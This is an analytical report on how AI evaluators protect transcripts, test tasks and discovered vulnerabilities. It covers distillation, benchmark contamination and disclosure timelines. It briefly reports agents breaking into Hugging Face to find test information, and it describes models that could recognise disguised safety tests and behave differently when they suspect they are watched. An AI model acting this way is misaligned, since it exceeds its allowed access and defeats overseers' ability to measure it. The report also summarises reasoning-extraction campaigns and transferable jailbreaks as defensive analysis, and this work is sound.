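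Full reasoning makes better training material than a final answer because it records the method. If a model repairs a program, the answer may be one corrected line. The reasoning might include three wrong guesses about the cause and the checks that ruled them out, and a student model trained on it gets practice making those checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) warns that outsiders can use sampled reasoning to bypass a closed model's guardrails.

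An internal study in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) suggests that access to a model's exact reasoning gives a distiller a real but limited advantage. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. The version trained on exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After a further round of training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget OpenAI tested, and the other version did better at smaller budgets. Ordinary transcripts are therefore useful to a distiller even without the raw reasoning.

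### Would an evaluator's transcripts be enough?

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for three campaigns to distil Claude, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
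| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which uses them to argue for export controls on chips. China has publicly rejected American claims about distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Still, the figures are the best available rough guide to how much data a distiller collects.

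How an evaluator's archive compares in size with DeepSeek's reported collection depends on the kind of test. An evaluator that runs 200 tasks ten times each on three versions of a model produces 6,000 transcripts. If each transcript is one question and one answer, the archive is 4% of the size of DeepSeek's collection. If each one records an AI agent taking 50 steps, and every step counts as an exchange, the archive holds 300,000 exchanges, twice DeepSeek's total. But those exchanges would still come from only 200 tasks, and a distiller wants as much variety as possible.

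One evaluator's files are therefore probably too few and too repetitive to reproduce a frontier model's general ability. They might be enough to improve a student model at one narrow skill, such as hacking, if the tests concentrated on it. The campaign figures can't settle this, because the companies may have collected more than they needed.

Each of an evaluator's transcripts may also be worth more to a distiller than one the distiller could collect itself. Some contain raw reasoning or a helpful-only model's answers, and others come from models that nobody else can use yet. Distillers evidently value the newest models' outputs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

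Stolen transcripts also get round the developer's defences against distillation. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns in incoming prompts, such as thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, but a thief who takes an evaluator's archive sends no prompts. The thief might also find a buyer, since Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts.

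Outsiders already try to extract raw reasoning from AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into revealing their reasoning without breaking into any database. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If those results hold outside OpenAI's tests, the copies that evaluators keep will become a more attractive target.

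### Architecture, source code and training methods

In capability reconstruction, one of the seven risks that Hurel and colleagues distinguish, a rival reproduces a model's capabilities without its weights or transcripts. The rival uses knowledge of the architecture, the training software's source code, the choice and order of training data, and the techniques that shape the model's behaviour. Developers learn what works through expensive experiments, many of which fail, and a rival who knows which ones succeeded can skip the rest.

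An engineer who remembers which training methods worked and which did not can give a rival the results of months of work in one conversation. The rival still needs computing power, data and skilled staff to rebuild the model, so this is much slower than running stolen weights. But while stolen weights become outdated, the knowledge may also help the rival build its next model.

Evaluators have good reasons to ask for at least some of these details. If the training data included problems much like the test tasks, a high score is weaker evidence of the model's ability. If the developer trained the model to keep certain thoughts out of its reasoning, their absence is not reassuring. Hurel and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that evaluators who don't know a model's design may misjudge what caused its answers. Evaluators rarely need the full details of how a model was built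 to make these judgments, and Anthropic withholds the architecture even from METR's embedded team.

Hurel and colleagues illustrate capability reconstruction with the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2025 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He allegedly took information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that too little is known to say whether anyone copied a model as a result. An employee would also normally have far wider access to a company's systems than an evaluator would.

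Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers share design information only with those who need it and put non-compete clauses in evaluators' contracts. These clauses can deter deliberate copying, but they offer little protection against an evaluator who reuses a technique without remembering where they learned it.

### Unpublished results and threat models

A developer's internal evaluation results include scores, failed tests and transcripts. Its threat models describe who might misuse a model and how. Evaluators want both so they can check the developer's conclusions and look for dangers it has overlooked.

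Sometimes outsiders can realistically examine only a developer's internal results. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated this work. OpenAI instead gave outside assessors its methods and results to review over several weeks, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

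Hurel and colleagues point out in their matrix that leaked results can reveal a developer's direction and its models' weaknesses. Gaps in a threat model may also help an attacker. For example, a developer whose threat model covers attacks by email but not by phone may not be watching for phone calls.

### Harm to competition and harm to safety

Developers often mark all this material simply as confidential, which does not show whom a leak would hurt. A cheaper way to train a model would be very valuable to a competitor with good safeguards, who could use it to build a better product, but of little value to a criminal with no interest in selling AI. Wording that gets past a filter would help the criminal a great deal and the competitor very little.

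Distillation does both kinds of harm. The teacher's developer loses part of its lead, and Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that the student may acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Their warning is plausible because those safeguards include filters and account checks, which a student can't learn from the teacher's answers. But both companies stand to lose money from distillation, and a company that distils a model could add its own safeguards.

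A single report can cause both kinds of harm. For example, an account of a hacking test might explain which change in training improved the model's skill and also quote the request that got past its filters. An evaluator should mark these passages separately because they may need to stay secret for different lengths of time. The quoted request becomes much less dangerous once the developer fixes the filter, but the training method may stay valuable until competitors discover it themselves.

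## Why must test tasks stay secret, and what does a leak do to the results?

Test tasks usually belong to the evaluator, unlike system prompts and training methods, which belong to the developer and which an evaluator might fail to protect. The developer whose model is being tested is the organisation best placed to misuse the tasks.

An evaluator might give a model a few hundred programming problems and use its score to estimate how well it would do on similar problems it has never seen. If the model saw the test problems or their answers during training, which is known as contamination, part of the score reflects memory and the estimate is too high.

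A leak can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. If a model has trained on the tasks in a hacking test, it will seem better at hacking than it is, and its developer may hold back a release unnecessarily. A model that has learned to refuse the particular requests in a safeguards test will seem safer than it is, and people may rely on safeguards that fail against other requests.

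### How a task gets out

Some tasks are public before anyone turns them into a test. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, consists of 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). The model must write its own solution to each problem, but the projects' programmers published theirs long ago. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that many developers train their models on the same public code.

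Other tasks start out secret, but the people who write them may leak them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the contractors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or work on them in the online tools Overleaf and Colab. Using email, Overleaf or Colab would have put a copy on another company's servers.

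Running the test on a closed model also exposes the tasks to its developer. The developer may guarantee not to log them, but Trask and colleagues warn that such guarantees rely on trust and that questions could still slip into later training by accident. A tested system may also search for information about its test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A published transcript contains the task and often the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* therefore directs readers to the logs for its public questions if they want to see how the test works.

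Even scores can reveal information about hidden tasks. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle competitions used the same 100 hidden tasks in four contests between 2020 and 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. A contestant who changes a program, resubmits it and sees the score rise learns a little about the tasks. One score reveals almost nothing, but over thousands of scores, programs can become tailored to those 100 tasks.

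Once a task is online, a developer may collect it along with billions of web pages. Developers try to filter tests out of their training data, but the filters can fail. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that a bug in OpenAI's filtering script let several tests into GPT-3's training data. Parts of another test, BIG-bench, later got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and OpenAI decided not to evaluate the model on that test.

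### Public, semi-private, private and reserve sets

Evaluators often divide their tasks into sets and protect some more strictly than others. There are four main kinds:

- A public set is open to anyone. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, comes with all its tasks, grading tests and reference solutions.
- A semi-private set stays unpublished, but the evaluator sends it to closed models through their developers' APIs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test made of small interactive games, has 55 games of this kind and acknowledges a small risk that they will leak.
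- A private set never goes through a commercial API. ARC-AGI-3 keeps another 55 games for its official competition and gives them only to a very small number of partners.
- A reserve set stays unused until the evaluator needs it to check the others. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench, set aside 858 problems to test for contamination in future.

A test set that its owner calls private may be only semi-private by this definition. Epoch AI calls the unpublished FrontierMath problems private, but it tests closed models on them, and one developer has had many of the problems and solutions from the start. Some private tasks also contain other people's property. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 problems built from start-ups' code, which the test's makers cannot legally publish.

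Evaluators can use a reserve set to detect leaks by comparing a model's scores on it with its scores on the public set. If a model solves 70% of the public tasks but only 45% of the reserve tasks, the public ones have probably leaked, provided that both sets are equally hard and the evaluator ran them in the same way. SWE-Bench Pro's reserve set mirrors its public set but draws on different software projects. ARC-AGI-3's sets suit this comparison much less well because its 25 public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones.

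Differences in how the evaluator runs the sets can also produce a gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system solved 76.1% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. To protect the semi-private puzzles, Land had to run them under a zero-data-retention rule, a form of non-logging guarantee. He found that this rule lowered the system's accuracy, so the gap of about three points is weak evidence of contamination.

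### How much a leak raises a score

Suppose that a share c of the tasks has leaked. The model's true success rate is p, and its success rate on the leaked tasks is m. The score that the evaluator sees is then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

If a model can solve 40% of a test's tasks without having seen them, but 30% of the tasks have leaked and it gets 95% of those right, its score is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 95% = 56.5%. The leak has added 16.5 percentage points.

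This assumes that the leaked tasks are as hard as the rest. If they were easier, the model would have solved more of them anyway, and the leak would add less to its score. Suppose the model could have solved 60% of the leaked tasks without help, and its true rate over the whole test is still 40%. The observed score would then be 50.5%, with only 10.5 points due to the leak.

The next table keeps m at 95% and goes back to equally hard tasks.

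| True success rate | Score with 10% leaked | Score with 30% leaked | Score with 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |

When all models are equally exposed to a leak, weak models gain the most, so the models look more alike than they are. If only one model is exposed, the ranking can change. For example, a contaminated model that can solve 40% of the tasks but scores 56.5% would rank above a clean model that can solve 50%.

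In practice, the evaluator sees only the final score, so they can't tell which tasks leaked and leave them out. A score of 56.5% could come from the leak described above or from a model that never saw the tasks and can solve 56.5% of them.

### What copying a test into the training data does

The formula takes m as given, but its value depends on how well the model has memorised the leaked tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by contaminating models on purpose. They trained language models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

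When the training data contained up to about 10 copies of the test tasks, models scored close to clean models, which had not trained on the tasks. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The contaminated models gained by memorising the test problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording or only the numbers, these models did no better than clean ones. Making the models choose words more randomly also exposed the memorisation. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak.

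The threshold of 100 copies doesn't apply to frontier models. In the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, a far larger share than a leaked test would have in a frontier model's training data. But frontier models are thousands of times larger, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The small models also had almost no mathematical ability, so they could only reproduce solutions they had memorized. A capable model may need to remember only one detail of a leaked solution to work out the rest.

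Proof that a model has seen a test is a reason to doubt its score, but it doesn't show how far the score is off. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that training on even one copy of the test made its text more predictable to almost all the models than unlimited training on clean text would have. But the single copy barely changed their scores.

Outsiders studying finished models have less evidence to work with. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 openly available models using MATH and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the problems and checked whether each model predicted the original wording better than the paraphrase. About half the models seemed to have trained on the practice problems that the tests' makers publish for training. Many developers consider this acceptable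 if they disclose it. Trask and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of leaked benchmark data, which is accurate only if published practice problems count as leaked data.

Xu and colleagues had less complete evidence about the test questions themselves. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from the MATH test set. Their main comparison, between practice and test problems, would also miss a model that had trained on both.

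### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check the SWE-bench problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers used it to advertise new models, and OpenAI used it to track dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

The first of OpenAI's two reasons was flaws in the test itself, a separate issue from leaks. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole test. In one case the grading tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a model could write a good solution and still fail.

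The second reason was contamination, which can help a model pass even a flawed task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, the original solution to each task and 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

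The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen parts of the test, but it does not estimate how much this raised their scores. The 31 surprising successes amount to 6.2% of the test, but some may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

An earlier comparison also suggested that exposure to a test raises scores. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested AI agents on recent problems, and the best agent solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.2% on SWE-bench. Much of that gap could come from the recent problems being harder. But among the recent problems, the best agent solved more of those from projects that SWE-bench had used (22.96%) than of those from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were generally simpler.

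### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that a test's makers put in every file of the test. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. The string can also reveal a leak afterwards, because a model that can write it out has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

Filtering works only if the developer searches for the canary string and removes the text that contains it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries don't stop a developer who wants the test in the training data to raise its scores. Filtering may also fail when the developer means well. Parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data even though BIG-bench carries canary strings. The string is also lost when someone copies a question into a forum post without it.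 For SWE-bench, a canary would not have removed the original solutions from the public code.

OpenAI recommends strict canary filtering and password protection for published tests. A password prevents automatic collection of the files but doesn't stop a person from sharing them.

Other methods look for contamination without a marker. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes one for programming tests that needs only the model's text output, so outsiders can use it on closed models. The paper warns that a false accusation could damage the reputation of a test or a model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a determined cheat can hide the evidence of contamination. Detection can support secrecy, but these findings suggest it is a poor replacement for it.

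### The FrontierMath dispute

Keeping test problems secret doesn't protect a test from people who already have them. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved around 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

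The LessWrong post then drew attention to OpenAI's connection to FrontierMath and reported that contributors had not known of it. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the test, and explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a hold-out set. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised for not insisting on more openness, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

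Commenters on the post doubted that this was enough. One contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI was keeping the agreement. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can run the test on many experimental models and keep the training methods that score best. The final model has never seen the problems, but its developer has chosen it partly for its ability to solve them. A verbal promise not to train doesn't clearly rule this out, and competitors without access to the problems could not do the same.

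The hold-out set was meant to settle the matter, but Epoch AI's staff described it inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote as though it existed, while the organisation's lead mathematician said it was still in development. Epoch AI later explained that it was finalising 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that a proper test needs problems nobody at OpenAI has seen.

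Romer's objection is sound. Withholding the solutions stops a developer from training on them directly, but a company that has the problem statements can hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar problems. The hold-out set is also small, with only 50 problems. A model with a true success rate of 25% could by chance score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on it, so the set could expose only a large amount of cheating.

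There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI measured o3's score at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap looks suspicious, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the problem set had since changed. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath in November 2026, and Epoch AI now discloses this on the test's page.

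### When a model recognises a test

So far the harm has come from leaked questions and answers, but a description of the test may be enough to spoil a test of behaviour. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model will copy itself to another computer when it thinks nobody is watching. The evaluator invents a company, gives the model a dull office task and leaves a password where the model will find it. If the model was trained on articles about this scenario, it may recognise the set-up and leave the password alone, even though it would have used the password in a real company.

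Changing the names and numbers helps less here than in a mathematics test, because the model may recognise the general pattern. It can learn that pattern from the evaluator's published methods, sample transcripts and newspaper reports, even if every task file stays secret.

The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign that a model can recognise a test's format. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on its older ARC-AGI puzzles, the foundation gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or explaining that each number stands for a colour. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours the test uses for those numbers. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a great deal of ARC-AGI data.

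The Gemini 3 case shows that a model can identify a test from its structure alone. However, a puzzle format is much easier to recognise than a disguised safety test, and nothing suggests that Gemini 3 changed its behaviour because it had identified the puzzle's source. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep the details of disguised tests out of public reports and to read the model's chain of thought for signs of recognition.

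Published examples can also teach a model the general style of a capability test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The hidden tasks then no longer measure how the model handles something new, even though they stay secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a new form of contamination. In response, ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden games that are very different from the public ones.

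### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Outsiders cannot find and correct errors in secret test tasks. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It then audited those tasks too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If all the tasks had been secret, only the organisation that made the test could have done this.

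FrontierMath had at least as many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. By then people had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Even without errors, a score on hidden problems is hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the public cannot tell whether a higher score reflects better mathematical ability or just problems that turned out to be easy for an AI.

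Anyone who doubts a public test can check it for errors, but that does not guarantee that anyone will find them quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI announced its audit, roughly as long as Epoch AI took to announce the FrontierMath errors.

Evaluators can compromise by publishing a sample of a test's problems, as Epoch AI did with 12 FrontierMath problems. If 42% of a test's problems have errors, a random sample of 12 would contain about five faulty ones on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 700. But evaluators rarely choose their samples at random. They tend to pick clear examples, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for its public games, and those are probably less likely to have errors. A sample drawn by an outsider would be more convincing.

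*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, proposes that evaluators give the public a general account and share sensitive details with governments or independent oversight bodies. For hazardous test questions, such as those about weapons, this restricted sharing may be the only safe way to allow an outside check. The network also wants evaluators to keep part of every test unpublished, and thinks impartial third parties should hold that part. It doesn't specify how much to withhold, but believes the share must be large to greatly reduce contamination, because developers can generate new training material from whatever becomes public.

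Each reviewer is another person who could leak the tasks, and the evaluator may not be free to choose the reviewers. Under the original FrontierMath agreement, Epoch AI could not share the questions and answers commissioned by OpenAI without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore decide who reviewed a test of its own models. An evaluator who wants independent reviewers needs to secure the right to share the tasks with them before accepting funding.

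Evaluators can also publish the tasks once they retire a test. When nearly every model gets nearly every task right, the test no longer separates good models from better ones, so secrecy has little left to protect. Publication then lets outsiders check old results and learn which kinds of task were faulty. It comes too late to inform decisions people have already based on those results, and it isn't suitable for hazardous questions or tasks the evaluator plans to reuse in a new test.

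In mathematics, an evaluator can avoid most of the risk of a leak by using problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to submit its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems can be public because there are no solutions to leak. Of the five AI systems tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any, with a score of 3%. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Epoch AI lists each solution with its date, so that readers can see whether a model might have trained on it. None of the models it had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before any of the solutions appeared, but the next generation of models may have trained on all 17.

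## What happens to vulnerabilities found during a test before they are fixed?

Evaluators write their test tasks in advance, but they discover some of their most dangerous material during the test. This includes vulnerabilities (exploitable flaws) in other people's software and jailbreaks that defeat the model's safeguards. Until someone fixes such a flaw, an attacker could use the evaluator's notes as instructions for exploiting it.

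### Software flaws and safeguard flaws

Only the people who control a program's code can repair it for everyone. The vendor does this for a commercial product, while maintainers, often volunteers, do it for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy. The evaluator can suggest a fix but can't make anyone adopt it. Once a repair is released, users aren't protected until they install it.

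The developer is responsible for fixing a flaw in a model's safeguards, either by retraining the model or by changing a filter. If the model is closed, the fix reaches every user at once because the model runs on the developer's servers. But it is hard to tell whether the fix has worked. *FLARE-AI*, a 2026 paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, explains that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. It is one of several works that question whether software rules fit AI models. Suppose a jailbreak works in 40 of 100 attempts before retraining and in 1 of 100 afterward. An attacker can try more often, and a different wording may still work well. A filter strict enough to stop every variation would also block many honest requests.

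A jailbreak may also work on several developers' models, because those models are trained on much of the same text with similar methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures may transfer between models and that several parties may have to help fix them. A developer that receives a report can fix only its own model.

### From discovery to publication

Coordinated disclosure means telling the party able to fix a flaw first, and the public later under an agreed timetable. It has five steps:

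1. Find: a model or a tester comes across a possible flaw. The evaluator may already hold a usable secret, in a transcript that nobody has read yet.
2. Verify: someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. The secret is now more useful to a thief, because the notes confirm that the flaw is real and record how to trigger it.
3. Report: the evaluator sends the details to the owner of the software or model. Two organisations now hold the secret, and either could lose it.
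4. Patch: the owner releases a fix. Attackers can still use a software flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, and comparing the old code with the new may show them where the flaw was.
5. Publish: the evaluator or the owner releases the details. The flaw is no longer a secret, though it still endangers users who never update.

The evaluator therefore holds a usable secret from the first step until publication, and the secret is worth most before the patch.

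Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long set a deadline for patching flaws and publishing their details. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the details became public on day 77.

In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter timetables. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) says Google's Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. It allows seven days if attackers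 are already using the flaw. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

An evaluator's contract can hinder the third step. OpenAI's confidentiality terms for unreleased models, for example, may cover a description of a flaw in somebody else's software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives companies its Mythos models to find flaws in their own software. These partners also accepted confidentiality terms at first, but Anthropic loosened them in May 2026 so that partners could share findings with other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. An evaluator should secure the right to warn a software owner before testing starts, because negotiating it afterwards would take time the owner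 could spend on a fix.

### How the stock of unpatched flaws grows

The number of unpatched flaws an evaluator holds depends on how quickly it finds them and how long they take to fix:

unpatched flaws held = rate of discovery × average time to fix

If an evaluator finds 20 flaws a week and each takes 90 days to fix, it holds about 257 unfixed flaws at any time (20 × 90/7). The table gives the result for other rates and repair times.

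| Flaws found per week | 14 days to fix | 30 days | 90 days | 119 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 20 | 40 | 86 | 257 | 340 |
| 100 | 200 | 429 | 1,286 | 1,700 |

The formula assumes that discovery continues at a steady rate and that owners eventually fix everything. If an evaluator reports 20 flaws a week to maintainers who can fix only 15, the backlog grows by five a week and never levels off.

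The time to a fix must also be measured from when the evaluator discovers the flaw. If an evaluator finds 20 flaws a week and takes three weeks to verify and report each one, that adds 60 to the number of unfixed flaws it holds, however fast the owners work. The evaluator can shorten this part of the delay itself.

AI models have changed the rate of discovery much more than the repair time. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. If each flaw takes 90 days to repair, three discoveries a year leave an average of less than one unpatched flaw on file, while three a week leave about 39.

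A thief who steals a stock of unfixed flaws skips the work of finding and checking them. The files may also rank the flaws by severity and name the affected products, which makes it easy to choose a victim. A small evaluator can therefore become an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services within months of getting a model that is good at finding flaws, even if the evaluator's security and staff haven't changed. Testing on a simulated network with known flaws avoids much of this risk, but it can't show how well the model finds new ones.

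### What AI models found in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The affected projects include Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF (The Hacker News, 2026). VentureBeat reports that reviewers inside and outside the company vetted each candidate flaw before disclosure.

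A month later, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the same model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing and announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also began scanning open-source projects itself. The table shows the status of those findings on two dates. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and cover only flaws that Anthropic or others considered high-severity or critical. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard and cover all severities.

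| Stage | 22 May 2026, high and critical only | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 629 |

Not all of the reported flaws had been confirmed. Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those are probably false alarms.

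Very few candidates had led to a patch on either date. In May, Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90-day window and that it expected many more patches soon. By then, it had sent maintainers at least 1,484 reports of all severities. Even if all 629 patches known in November had fixed flaws from those reports, they would cover only 42% of them after more than five months. Some reports needed no patch, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling anyone, but the 90-day window does not fully explain the delay.

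Anthropic also reported in May that high-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with the backlog unless the average counts only flaws that had been fixed. An evaluator that used this average in the stock formula would badly underestimate how many unpatched flaws it would have to keep secret.

People were already the bottleneck in May, when Anthropic had 827 confirmed high-severity or critical flaws that it had not yet reported and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers can't cope if an evaluator sends everything at once, but reporting at a pace they can manage leaves the rest of the backlog in the evaluator's own files.

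Owners who search their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it.

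### How reliable are the counts?

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's disclosures since April and is much less impressed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. The ledger also marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Neither Garrity nor the dashboard explains why the two counts of fixes differ, but even 629 is small compared with the number of reports.

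Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity; VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. These results are a small independent check on Anthropic's report that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Both results can be right, because curl is one heavily examined project and the firms counted some bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix. Still, a high confirmation rate from reviewers doesn't guarantee that a maintainer will find the reports useful.

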